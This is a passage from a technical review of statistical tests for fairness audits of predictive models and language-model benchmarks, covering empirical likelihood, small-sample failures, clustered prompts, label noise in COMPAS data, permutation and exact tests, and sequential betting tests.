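Hjort and colleagues use the bootstrap to find a threshold for the empirical likelihood statistic. For each resample, they re-estimate the reference value, average the moment equations using that value, and subtract the corresponding average for the original data. They then compute the quadratic form n × (difference)ᵀ V̂₂⁻¹ (difference). They subtract the original average because the original data may contain a real disparity, and the threshold must be calculated as if there were none. The auditor doesn't need to solve for the empirical likelihood weights in each resample,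 which saves much of the computing time.

Bootstrapping signed disparities, such as the gap between Black and White defendants, is usually safe in large samples. Summary measures such as the largest absolute disparity are harder to bootstrap, as Lum and colleagues' simulations showed for the variance. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the bootstrap's validity depends on how smooth the estimated quantity is. The absolute value is not smooth at zero, which is the disparity's value under the null hypothesis, so the bootstrap may fail there.

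### Removing the reference value from the test

The last approach fits θ as part of the test. The auditor adds the reference group's moment equation to the others and minimizes the empirical likelihood statistic over θ, a step called profiling. With one reference group and K audited groups, there are K + 1 equations and one fitted value, which leaves K degrees of freedom. If the groups cover everyone and the reference is the overall average, there are K equations and K − 1 degrees of freedom.

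For the COMPAS predictive values, the best-fitting common rate is 61.9%, the share of all 3,028 high-risk Black and White defendants who reoffended. The profile statistic is 3.81, just below the 5% threshold of 3.84, with p = 0.051. The ordinary test for the difference between two proportions gives a statistic of 3.83.

Hjort and colleagues consider profiling, when it is available, easier than plugging in an estimate. Profiling requires a limited number of unknowns and moment equations that are smooth in them. A single reference value meets both requirements.

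For problems with thousands of unknowns, Chang and colleagues developed an alternative that combines the moment equations so that small errors in the unknown quantities cancel out. In a fairness audit, the cancellation is exact. Dividing each group's equation by the group's share, then subtracting the equation for White defendants from the one for Black defendants, removes θ and leaves the difference between the two groups' averages. An auditor who tests differences between groups directly therefore doesn't need a reference value.

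## How accurate the chi-squared threshold is in finite samples

If the covariance matrix accounts for the uncertainty in an estimated reference value, a joint statistic's distribution approaches the correct chi-squared distribution as the test set grows. But in a finite test set with small groups, rare errors or repeated prompts, a nominal 5% test can have a size close to zero or well over 50%, and the auditor cannot tell this from the p-value.

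### What the limit theorem promises

Tang and colleagues' theorem for a known reference value is typical. For a fixed list of groups, each with a fixed share of the cases and some variation in the metric, the probability of rejecting a true null approaches the nominal level as n grows. The theorem does not bound the gap between that probability and the nominal level at any particular n.

A useful bound would need some assumption about the true error rate. Suppose a group has 1,000 people and the model is wrong about one person in 10,000. About 90% of samples then contain no mistakes, so the estimated variance is zero. A million people would be enough to fix this. But an auditor who sees 1,000 correct predictions can't tell whether the error rate is 0.1% or 0.01%, and so can't tell how many people the approximation needs.

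Tang and colleagues mention that the Bartlett correction, a small rescaling of the statistic, can reduce the coverage error of empirical likelihood from the order of 1/n to 1/n². However, their algorithms compare the uncorrected statistic with the ordinary chi-squared threshold, so they don't get this improvement. The theory behind the correction also assumes a smoother distribution than that of a metric that takes only the values 0 and 1.

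### How fast the number of groups can grow

Hjort and colleagues study what happens to empirical likelihood when the number of groups, p, grows along with the data. For a bounded metric such as accuracy, they prove that the chi-squared approximation still works if

p³/n → 0

When the groups are separate samples of equal size, n is the number of cases in each group. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix must also be bounded away from zero and infinity. This rules out groups whose results hardly vary and groups that almost duplicate each other.

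Metrics with occasional extreme values, such as prediction errors in dollars, need slower growth. If q is the highest power of the metric that has a finite average, the condition becomes

p^(3 + 6/(q − 2)) / n → 0

The exponent is 4 when q = 8 and 6 when q = 4. Much of the difficulty comes from estimating the covariance matrix. If the auditor knew the matrix, the corresponding quadratic statistic would need only p/n → 0, provided the metric had finite sixth moments.

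These conditions are rates, and they are sufficient but not necessary. An auditor with ten groups can't conclude from them that each group needs 1,000 people, because if p³/n tends to zero, so does 100p³/n or p³/(100n). In the simulation below, empirical likelihood works quite well with ten groups of 200, where p³/n = 5. With one group of 30, p³/n is only 0.03, but the test fails badly if errors are rare.

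### A simulation with up to ten groups

Tang and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with a known reference value. They divided the cases into 2, 5 or 10 groups of equal expected size and used the squared prediction error as the metric. In one model the noise had the same variance everywhere, and in the other the variance differed between groups. They repeated each simulation 2,000 times and counted how often the nominal 95% confidence region contained the true disparities. These are the results for the first model:

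| Groups | Total cases | Empirical likelihood | Euclidean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 10 | 8,000 | 95.1% | 94.9% |

With 2,000 repetitions, each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Empirical likelihood is therefore close to its target throughout, while the Euclidean version has a size of about 9% with ten groups and 2,000 cases. The second model gives similar results. The bootstrap that Tang and colleagues used for comparison had 89% to 93% coverage and didn't improve with more data, which suggests that the low coverage comes more from how they set up the comparison than from small samples.

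The Euclidean version does worse because squared errors are skewed. A sample with few large errors has both a low average and a low estimated variance, so the test divides a chance disparity by a standard error that is too small. For a single group of 200 such cases, a standard approximation gives a size of about 6%. The joint test is worse because it sums ten squared ratios, each slightly too large on average.

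The simulation leaves out the conditions that cause the most trouble in audits. It has at most ten groups, the smallest of which have about 200 members, and it doesn't include a yes-or-no metric with rare errors or an estimated reference value.

### Groups with no errors

When a group is small and errors are rare, the Wald test's false positive rate can depend almost entirely on how the software handles division by zero. Suppose a model's true error rate is 2% in every group, and the auditor tests each group against a fixed standard of 2%. In a group of 30, the chance of no errors is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. The estimated variance is then zero, and the Wald statistic divides a two-point disparity by zero. If the software treats the result as infinite, a nominal 5% test of this group rejects a true null 55% of the time. If the software skips groups with no errors, the test rejects only when the group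 has five or more errors, which happens 0.03% of the time.

The chance of seeing no errors in a group falls slowly as the group gets bigger. At a 2% error rate, a group needs 228 people before that chance drops below 1%. In an audit of 20 groups with 200 people each, there is still a 30% chance that at least one group has no errors.

Empirical likelihood fails on the same samples, as it did for the group with 20 correct answers out of 20. It requires zero to lie inside the convex hull of the vectors gᵢ, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If a group has no errors, its entry in gᵢ is 0.02 for every member and 0 for everyone else, so zero is at best on the edge of the hull. One such group makes the joint statistic infinite, regardless of the results in the other groups.

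Hjort and colleagues note that this can happen more often as the number of dimensions grows. They show that, for bounded metrics that keep varying in every direction, it becomes increasingly rare if (p log p)/n → 0. This condition is much weaker than p³/n → 0, but we still can't use it to judge a particular group of 30.

The Euclidean version is also unreliable when a group has no errors. Its formula can give some cases negative weights, so it usually returns a finite statistic, but that statistic is too large. For disjoint groups, the formula implies that an error-free group adds at least its number of members to the statistic, whatever the reference value. An error-free group of 30 therefore adds at least 30, while a group with no disparity should add about 1. In an audit of 20 groups of 30, a single error-free group raises the statistic to at least 31.6, just above the 5% threshold of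 31.4. On average about 11 of the 20 groups would have no errors, so the test would reject a true null almost every time.

Many language-model tests have cells this small. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a set of around 300 research-level problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems. Their coverage of 92.5% for 100 cases is an average, and the worst results are lower. For a model with a true accuracy of 98%, an exact calculation shows that the same interval has a coverage of only 87%.

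They deliberately do not name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because it depends too much on the context. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for tests with fewer than 100 cases and warns against bootstrap intervals for tests that small. Arawjo's software chooses a method based on the data type and sample size, and reports no statistics below 15 cases.

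### Rules about expected counts

Pearson's test against the 2% standard gives a finite result even for a group with no errors, but the error counts are too small to follow a normal distribution. A nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of 2.2% for one group of 30 and about 9% for 20 such groups tested together.

The size moves from too low to too high because of the variance of each group's contribution. For a group of n people with true error rate p, the squared statistic z² averages exactly 1, as it should, but its variance is

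2 + (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (np(1 − p))

where the chi-squared distribution has 2. The extra term is roughly 1 divided by the expected number of errors. For a group of 30 with 0.6 expected errors, the variance is 3.5. Adding more groups of this kind doesn't help, because every group brings the same excess, and the size approaches 11%.

The traditional textbook rule required an expected count of at least 5 in every cell of the table. In 1954 William Cochran relaxed this to allow expected counts below 5 in up to a fifth of the cells, as long as none fell below 1. Later simulations mostly showed that the older rule was too strict for Pearson's test. Kinley Larntz concluded in 1978 that expected counts above 1 are usually enough at the 5% level. In 2007 Ian Campbell recommended a minimum expected count of 1 for two-by-two tables, using a slightly adjusted statistic.

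Those studies looked mainly at small tables. With many groups and a 2% error rate, the variance formula implies that the test's size approaches 5.8% when each group has five expected errors (250 people) and 8.6% when each has one (50 people). The rule of 5 is therefore reasonable for an audit of many groups. It applies to errors as well as correct predictions, so a group of 200 fails it at a 2% error rate, with only four expected errors. The COMPAS accuracy table passes easily, since its smallest expected count is 368.

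An auditor whose counts are too small can use exact or resampling methods to set the threshold.

### When groups share the same questions

The limit theorem also assumes that cases are independent. Bias tests for language models often violate this assumption by design. A developer writes a prompt template, such as a request for career advice, and fills it with different names to suggest different sexes or ethnicities. Each template then appears in every group, so cases are paired across groups. A template may also appear several times within a group, so cases may be clustered as well.

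The language groups in MGSM are paired because they share the same school mathematics problems, translated into each language. Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points for a model's overall score after accounting for the shared problems, compared with 0.86 from the simple formula. With ten versions of each problem, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between a model's scores on two versions of the same problem.

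Suppose an auditor treats the ten languages' scores as independent, although they come from the same problems, and that accuracy and correlation are the same for all ten. An unusually hard set of problems lowers every score together, so the gaps between languages vary less than they would with separate problems. A nominal 5% test of equal accuracy that ignored this pairing would reject too rarely, with a size of only 0.5%. If the auditor instead compared every language with a fixed standard, the same hard problems would push all ten below it at once, and the test would reject too often, with a size of about 8%.

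Clustering can have a much larger effect. If each template supplies m cases to a group, and two cases from the same template have correlation ρ, the variance of the group's average is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what the simple formula gives. Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of school mathematics problems by changing details such as names and numbers. The correlation was about 0.74. With ten versions of each problem, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones.

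When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the nominal 95% interval covered the true score 99% of the time. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, the interval was about as wide but covered the true score only 51% of the time. The size of this effect depends heavily on the benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation between tasks from the same repository was typically only 0.03 or 0.04.

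In a name-swapping test, clustering and pairing both affect the standard error of the gap between groups. Suppose an auditor fills each of 20 templates with ten women's names and ten men's names, giving 200 cases per group. The model is right 80% of the time for both groups, with a correlation of 0.74 between cases that share a template and a group, and 0.70 between cases that share only a template. The next table gives the standard error of the gap between women and men, depending on whether the auditor allows for clustering and pairing, and the resulting size of a nominal 5% test by the normal approximation.

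| The auditor allows for | Standard error of the gap | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.0 points | 1.6% |
| Clustering within each group | 11.1 points | Practically 0% |
| Pairing of individual cases | 2.2 points | 19% |
| Both | 3.2 points | 5% |

Correcting for only pairing or only clustering is worse than correcting for neither. A test that allows only for clustering has almost no power, because its standard error includes differences in difficulty between templates, even though these cancel out of the gap. Allowing only for pairing treats 200 pairs as independent when they come from only 20 templates.

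The simplest way to allow for both is to average the women's scores and the men's scores within each template, subtract one average from the other, and treat the 20 differences as the data. Miller gives an equivalent formula for comparing two models on clustered questions. To test more than two groups jointly, the auditor calculates a list of differences for each template and estimates the covariance matrix from those lists.

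The sample size is then the number of templates, which can be small. With ten groups and 20 templates, the auditor has to estimate a nine-by-nine covariance matrix from 20 lists of differences. Even if the differences are exactly normal, a nominal 5% test using the chi-squared threshold then rejects a true null hypothesis about 44% of the time. With 100 templates, it still does so about 9% of the time. Adding names to each template does not fix this.

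Other standard methods are also inaccurate with few clusters. When Qiu resampled whole templates, a common remedy, intervals based on ten templates covered the true score 85% of the time. For SWE-bench tasks drawn from a single repository, coverage was zero, since one repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests by estimating the correlation from earlier evaluations and widening the simple interval accordingly. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, neither the simple nor the clustered standard error worked for small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters did well at every sample size.

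Running each prompt several times adds another layer of clustering, and the right standard error depends on whether the conclusion is meant to cover only the prompts tested or new ones too. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) describes a finding from code evaluation, where the interval that treated all runs as independent was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. Repeated runs are enough if an auditor only wants to know whether a chatbot treats two groups differently on these exact prompts, but the auditor needs more prompts to make a claim about how it treats people in general.

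### Errors in the recorded outcomes

More independent data would eventually solve all these sampling problems, but it doesn't help if outcomes are recorded wrongly more often in some groups than in others. Suppose a model is equally accurate for two groups, at about 80%, but faulty records lower one group's measured accuracy by one percentage point. With 25,000 people in each group, a 5% test detects this false disparity 80% of the time, and that probability approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

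The COMPAS data have this weakness because they record arrests, while the score is meant to predict offences. Someone who reoffends without being caught counts as a person who didn't reoffend. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how many hidden reoffenders it would take to change the result of a fairness test.

They first tested whether Black and White defendants with equal scores reoffended at equal rates (calibration). A Pearson test across the ten score levels gave a statistic of 9.36 and p = 0.49, so the recorded data show no sign of miscalibration. They then supposed that some White defendants recorded as not reoffending had in fact done so. For simplicity, they treated the records of Black defendants as correct, so the hidden reoffenders represent the excess among White defendants relative to Black defendants.

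Twenty hidden reoffenders, roughly 1% of the White defendants, were enough to make the test reject. This is a worst case, because all 20 have to be at score level 8, where the recorded gap between Black and White defendants was largest. Fogliato and colleagues also tried a milder version that capped hidden reoffenders at 10% of the recorded ones at each score level. Rejection then took 30, spread over levels 6, 7 and 8. They don't claim that these people exist, but the arrest records don't rule them out.

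The error can also go the other way. For a risk score that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing data, the same test gave a statistic of 164 and a p-value of practically zero. White offenders were rearrested less often than Black offenders with similar scores. But the score could still have been calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders, at the right score levels, had reoffended without being arrested. They would have made up 6.9% of White reoffenders.

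Some language-model tests have a similar problem because another model grades the answers. Arawjo notes that such judges can give higher scores to longer or more confident answers. If a chatbot writes longer answers for one group, the scores may show a difference in quality that human graders wouldn't see. Close agreement with human graders isn't enough to prevent this. For many numerical measures of agreement, Arawjo found that the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The recommended remedy is for people to grade a random subset, estimate the judge's bias from it, and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the test. The COMPAS auditor has no such subset, because nobody has a record of the offences that didn't lead to an arrest.

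## Setting the threshold without the chi-squared distribution

When groups are small or errors are rare, an auditor can often keep the joint statistic and replace only the chi-squared threshold. Some replacements hold the false positive rate to 5% at any sample size, but they usually either test a narrower null hypothesis than equal averages or have less power. None of the replacements helps when outcomes are recorded incorrectly.

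### Shuffling the group labels

In a permutation test, the auditor shuffles the group labels among the test cases many times, recomputing the joint statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, whose statistic is at least as large as the observed value. If 19 of 999 shuffles match or exceed that value, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 2%.

If the metric has the same distribution in every group, the observed arrangement is one of many equally likely ones, so the chance that its statistic ranks in the top 5% is at most 5%. This holds for any sample size and any statistic. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, trace this theorem to Wassily Hoeffding in 1952. They add that the guarantee still holds for a random sample of shuffles, as long as the original arrangement is counted among them. The number of shuffles limits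 how small a p-value can get, so with a Bonferroni correction for 83 groups, the auditor needs at least 1,659 shuffles before any group can be significant at the 5% level.

The auditor can handle overlapping groups by shuffling whole profiles (sex, age band and ethnicity together) among people. Every shuffle then has the same group sizes and overlaps as the original data. This gives a valid threshold even for the largest of the 83 test statistics, whose distribution has no simple formula.

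Shuffling can't test whether groups meet a fixed standard. If every group has 60% accuracy against a standard of 65%, the shuffled data look like the original. But for a metric that takes only the values 0 and 1, the standard determines the whole distribution, so the auditor can simulate groups with exactly 65% accuracy and use the results to set the threshold.

### When only the averages are equal

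For accuracy, where equal averages mean equal distributions, the permutation test is exact. For ratings or errors in dollars, it can fail if the groups' spreads differ. Write σ for a group's standard deviation and n for its size. In large samples, the difference between the averages of groups A and B has these variances:

actual variance = σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B

variance after shuffling ≈ σ_A²/n_B + σ_B²/n_A

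Shuffling the group labels has the effect of dividing each group's variance by the other group's size. Suppose A has 100 cases and a standard deviation of 3, and B has 900 cases and a standard deviation of 1. The true standard error of the difference in averages is 0.30, but the shuffled data give 0.14. A nominal 5% test then rejects about 36% of the time, although the averages are equal. If the larger group has the larger spread instead, the test almost never rejects.

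DiCiccio and colleagues show that rates that look like simple proportions can have the same problem. In their simulation, a classifier misses 10% of the positive cases in each of two groups of 200 people. Group A has about 160 positive cases and group B about 40, but after shuffling each has about 100. The standard error of the gap between the miss rates is therefore 4.2 points in the shuffled data and 5.3 points in the original data. The nominal 5% test rejected in 12.2% of 10,000 simulations.

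Their remedy is to studentise the statistic, which means dividing the gap by its standard error and recalculating both for every shuffle. The real and the shuffled statistics then both approach a standard normal distribution, and the size in the simulation falls to 4.9%. If no formula for the standard error exists, the auditor can estimate it with a bootstrap. (Anyone programming this should know that the paper's algorithm has the final comparison the wrong way round. The p-value must count the shuffles that match or exceed the observed statistic, not those that fall below it.)

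DiCiccio and colleagues also describe shuffling positive and negative cases separately. For the miss rate, this keeps 160 positive cases in one group and 40 in the other, and the test is exact whenever the two groups' miss rates are equal.

An ordinary bootstrap without studentising rejected 10.8% of the time on the same data. One likely reason is that group B has only about four missed cases, too few for resampling to show how much that number varies. The paper recommends the studentised permutation test instead.

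They also criticise FairTest, an open-source auditing tool that runs a permutation test on the correlation between a protected attribute and the model's error, without studentising it. In one simulation with 2,000 cases, the attribute affected the spread of the errors but had no correlation with them. FairTest's method rejected the true null of zero correlation 75% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the studentised version. The example is extreme, since errors at the lowest attribute value are typically ten billion times as large as those at the highest. In a milder simulation, they tested the false null that the errors were independent of the attribute. FairTest's method rejected it only 1.0% of the time, less often than a test that rejects at random 5% of the time. The studentised test rejected it 5.0% of the time, so it had no useful power either.

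Unequal spreads can also lead an auditor to name the wrong group. They can make a test reject too often even when the true gap is small, and the auditor will then report the direction of the observed gap, which may be the opposite of the true one. Studentising limits the probability of this mistake to about 2.5% for a 5% test in large samples.

### Several groups and shared prompts

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, extend the studentised test to any fixed number of separate groups, using the Wald statistic for comparing groups with each other. The test is exact if all the groups have the same distribution. If only their averages are equal, its size approaches 5% as every group grows.

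That second guarantee can be weak in small samples. Chung and Romano simulated one-sided tests for equal medians using two normal distributions with the same median but very different spreads. The studentised test rejected 14.6% of the time with groups of 13 and 21, and 5.3% of the time with 401 in each group. At that larger size, the unstudentised test still rejected 22% of the time.

Even so, shuffling usually works better than the chi-squared threshold. *How to analyze data in a factorial design?* (2018) notes that the Wald test often gives far too many false positives in small to moderate samples, and *Permuting longitudinal data despite all the dependencies* (2015) found that the permutation distribution matched the statistic's distribution more closely than chi-squared did. Shuffling takes more computing time, but it loses no power in large samples, as Chung and Romano show for averages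 and *QANOVA* (2019) shows for quantiles.

The maximum test needs more care because the distribution of the largest studentised disparity also depends on the correlations between the disparities. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) describes Chung and Romano's 2016 fix, which uses a bootstrap within the permutation test to put the maximum on a common scale.

Shuffling also helps when groups share the same prompts, as long as the auditor shuffles within each prompt. In the earlier case of ten groups and 20 templates, the chi-squared threshold gave a size of about 44%. The auditor can instead average each group's scores within a template, then shuffle the ten group labels separately in every template. If the model's answers don't depend on the names, every such arrangement is equally likely, so the test is valid with only 20 templates. The noisy covariance matrix still reduces power, but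 it no longer inflates the false alarm rate, because the same noise affects every shuffle.

### Exact tests on tables of counts

The auditor can often calculate the permutation distribution for a table of correct and incorrect predictions without shuffling. The idea goes back to Ronald Fisher's 1935 tea experiment, which Ritzwoller and colleagues recount. A colleague said she could taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first, and Fisher gave her eight cups, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone guessing would get them all right with probability 1/70, or 1.4%.

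In an audit, the test conditions on the size of each group and the total number of errors. If the groups have the same true error rate, every way of distributing those errors among the people is equally likely, whatever that rate is, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate it. The p-value is the total probability of all tables at least as extreme as the observed one, with extremeness measured by Pearson's statistic, for example.

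The exact test is conservative because only a few tables are possible. In the tea experiment, getting at least three of the four cups right has a probability of 17/70, or 24%, so a 5% test can reject only for a perfect score, and its size is 1.4%. Similarly, if two groups of ten people have four errors between them, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 8.7%, so a 5% test cannot reject. If both groups have a true error rate of 20%, the nominal 5% exact test has a size of 0.8%. Pearson's test with the ordinary threshold comes closer, at 3.0%, but its size can exceed 5% with other groups.

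The test in Hoeffding's theorem has a size of exactly 5% because it rejects at random in borderline cases, but few auditors would want a finding of discrimination to depend on a random draw. With more groups or more errors there are more possible tables, so a test can usually get close to 5% without randomizing.

### Bootstrap thresholds and the Bartlett correction

The bootstrap and the Bartlett correction adjust the threshold to the data's distribution, but neither guarantees the size in a finite sample.

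The bootstrap can account for skewed metrics and for the sampling error in an estimated reference value. It treats the observed sample as if it were the population, which is accurate only when the sample is large. If a model makes no errors on a group of 30, none of that group's resamples will contain any either, so the bootstrap will show no uncertainty in the group's error rate.

The Bartlett correction adjusts the average of the empirical likelihood statistic. With ν degrees of freedom the average should be ν, but in a sample of n cases it is closer to ν(1 + b/n). Dividing the statistic by 1 + b/n removes most of the difference, and for empirical likelihood it also brings the rest of the distribution closer to chi-squared. For a single group and a known reference value,

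b = kurtosis/2 − skewness²/3

If prediction errors are normal and the metric is the squared error, the kurtosis is 15 and the squared skewness is 8, so b is about 4.8. For a group of 200, this is equivalent to raising the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 3.93. The auditor usually has to estimate b from the same sample, and the formula describes only how the error shrinks as n grows. Rescaling also doesn't help with a group that has no errors, because its statistic is infinite and stays infinite.

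### Changing the method with the group's size

Ferrara and colleagues use different tests for large and small groups. They compare a group's rate of favourable decisions with the rate for everyone else, using four counts: favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If every count is at least 30, they use a Wald test. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian test.

The Bayesian test starts from a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible. The auditor updates the prior with the counts, draws many values of the disparity from the updated distribution, and takes the middle 95% as a credible interval. If the interval excludes zero, the test rejects the hypothesis of no disparity.

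Ferrara and colleagues use this framework to chart how extreme a small group's results must be to cross the threshold. In a group of ten, at least six members must receive a negative decision if 30% of the whole population does, eight if 40% does, and nine if 50% does. The 35-member minimum mentioned earlier, for a population with 90% negative decisions, comes from the same chart.

In the Wald branch, the test's size approaches 5% for any fixed true rate as the sample grows. The Bayesian branch's intervals, which Ferrara and colleagues describe as "calibrated for any sample size", are calibrated only on average over true rates drawn from the prior, so the size for a particular rate can be well above 5%.

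Suppose a tool turns down 2% of people in every group, and the rest of the population is so large that its rate is practically known. In a group of 30, the Bayesian test rejects whenever the tool turns down two or more people, which happens 12% of the time. The flat prior acts like adding one imaginary refusal and one imaginary approval to the group, and one extra refusal is large compared with the expected 0.6. This false rejection rate is still much lower than the 55% found earlier for a Wald test that treats division by zero as infinite.

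At a 2% refusal rate, a group needs about 1,500 members to get the Wald test, so most intersectional groups would get the Bayesian test. The method also tests one group at a time, so an auditor who wants a joint test has to add a correction such as Bonferroni's, which relies on each separate test having the right false positive rate.

### Testing by betting

All the tests so far assume that the auditor chooses the sample size in advance. An auditor of a deployed system may prefer to check the results every week and stop when the evidence is strong. But running a 5% test on each of ten weekly batches gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, the same as testing ten separate groups.

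*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a test based on an imaginary bettor who starts with $1. At each step, the auditor takes one new case from each of groups A and B, and the bettor stakes half of their current wealth on the model doing better on A's case. The wealth grows by half if the model is right only for A, falls by half if it is right only for B, and otherwise stays the same. Three wins would raise the wealth to $3.38, a tie would leave it there, a loss would cut it to $1.69, and two more wins would bring it to $3.80.

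If the model is equally accurate for both groups, wins and losses are equally likely and the expected wealth stays at $1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1/20. An auditor who rejects the null at $20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%, no matter how often they look or when they stop. If the true accuracies are 90% and 70%, the bettor wins on 27% of pairs and loses on 7%, and typically reaches $20 after about 50 pairs.

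In practice, the bettor doesn't know which group has the lower accuracy, so Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each result using the Online Newton Step method. The bettor can stake up to half the wealth on either group, and the stake may depend only on earlier results.

The betting test is valid even in small samples if the groups have equal averages, whereas the plain permutation test requires equal distributions. But the metric must have known limits, so that the bettor can't lose more money than they have. Errors measured in dollars can't be used unless the auditor caps them.

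The guarantee also reduces the test's power. Even with the best stake in hindsight, the wealth reaches $20 only when the estimated disparity is about 2.45 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 for a single test at a fixed sample size. An auditor who runs out of data can recover a little of this power by deciding at random whether to reject. If the wealth is $8, for example, the auditor may reject with probability 8/20. They can do this only once, and only if they collect no more data.

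Chugg and colleagues compared a betting test with permutation tests run on successive batches of credit and census data. Without a correction, the permutation tests had far too many false positives. Halving the significance level for each new batch fixed this when the data came from a stable population, but the permutation tests then usually took longer than the betting test to detect a real disparity.

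The auditor can also test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance by subtracting the tolerance from each observed difference and playing two betting games, one for each direction, with half the money in each. The stakes in these games must never be negative. Chugg and colleagues give a range that allows negative stakes, which would let the auditor profit when the gap is well within the tolerance and cause the test to reject an acceptable model.

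### Combining bets from several groups

To test more than two groups, Chugg and colleagues put them in a fixed order and play a game between each pair of neighbours. Ten groups need nine games, and the auditor rejects when the wealth in any game reaches 9 × $20 = $180. The order affects how long the audit takes to detect a disparity. If accuracy falls by one point from each group to the next, the first and last groups differ by nine points, but no game has a gap of more than one. The waiting time grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so this audit could take about 80 times as long as comparing the first and last groups directly.

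Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, instead play one game per group against a known reference value and combine the wealth from each game. The combined figure can be the largest wealth divided by the number of groups, the average, the product, or half the average plus half the product. The auditor rejects when this figure reaches 20. The next table shows two invented audits of ten groups.

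| Combined wealth | Every group has $1.50 | One group has $450, the others $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest, divided by ten | 0.15 | 45 |
| Average | 1.5 | 45 |
| Product | 58 | 0.9 |
| Balanced mix | 30 | 23 |

The product, like the sum of squares, detects weak evidence spread over many groups, while the largest wealth, like the maximum test, detects one bad group. The balanced mix rejects in both audits. Unlike averaging, multiplying is valid only if the groups' results are independent, so it doesn't suit overlapping groups such as women and people under 25.

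Bharti and colleagues simulated tests on 250 groups at the 1% significance level. When 75% of the groups had a disparity, the product rejected within about 50 steps, and the balanced mix was nearly as fast. When only 1% had one, the product hadn't rejected after 1,000 steps, while the balanced mix was about as fast as the average. They also tested a medical imaging model on ten combinations of image type and body part. Its predictions were biased by at least five points in eight of them, and the product and the balanced mix rejected first.

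Their theory suggests that with many affected groups, the waiting time for the product falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of groups. But another term in their bound doesn't shrink as k grows, and at ordinary significance levels that term is larger. The method also needs a new case from every group at each step, so its speed is limited by how often cases arrive from the rarest group. Chugg and colleagues handle uneven arrivals by waiting for both groups and averaging any extra cases that accumulate.

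### Choosing which cases to query

An auditor who can query the model directly may learn more by choosing which cases to test. But the cases are then no longer a random sample, which invalidates most of the tests above. Chugg and colleagues' betting test still works if the auditor selects cases at random with known probabilities and gives less weight to the kinds of people they oversample. The test takes longer because the auditor must scale down the bets to allow for the largest weights.

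Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, go further and choose each query based on earlier answers. Their auditor has a pool of unlabelled cases and learns "bias probes", functions that compare the model's decisions for people in different groups. The aim is to estimate the largest gap in average decisions between any two groups without reconstructing the whole model. The number of queries is at most of the order of

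(D + log(4/δ)) / ε

where ε is the permitted error, δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it, and D measures the complexity of the comparisons the probes must learn. Halving the permitted error therefore doubles the number of queries, whereas it quadruples the sample size for an ordinary average. The saving comes from assuming that the model belongs to a known class. For a large neural network, D may be too large or too hard to determine for the bound to be useful.

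Ajarra and Basu also cover owners who alter some answers to hide a disparity, provided the probability of altering any one comparison stays below one half. Their method doesn't test a null hypothesis or produce a p-value, and it measures gaps in decisions, not in accuracy. An auditor would still need the true outcomes to compare false positive rates.

| Method | Null | Guarantee | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
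| Plain permutation | Equal distributions | Size at most 5% in any sample | Can fail when only the averages are equal |
| Studentised permutation | Equal averages | Exact for equal distributions, otherwise large-sample | Small groups with unequal spreads |
| Exact test on counts | Equal rates | Size at most 5% in any sample | Low power with few errors |
| Bootstrap | Equal averages or a fixed standard | Large-sample | Groups with few or no errors |
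| Bartlett correction | Same as the empirical likelihood test | Large-sample, with a smaller error | Groups with no errors |
| Size-adaptive test | One group equals everyone else | Large-sample, or on average over a prior | Rare outcomes in small groups |
| Betting | Equal averages, a known reference or a tolerance | Size at most 5% at every look | Needs stronger evidence and a bounded metric |
| Active auditing | None (estimates the largest gap) | Bounded error with a chosen probability | Needs a known class of models |

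## What a non-significant result shows

The joint test on New York's 14 selection rates gave a p-value of 0.26. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, by Tang and colleagues, proposes an algorithm that returns "Model fairness certified" whenever the joint p-value is at or above the significance level, so a result like this would certify the hiring tool as fair. Yet one of the 14 groups had only 17 people, and its selection rate was 11 points below the highest.

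### The missing premise

The rule is based on the 95% confidence region, the set of all lists of disparities that the joint test would not reject. In large samples, and with a known reference value, this region contains the true disparities 95% of the time. If the region also contains the list in which every group's disparity is zero, someone applying the rule concludes that the model satisfies the fairness requirement.

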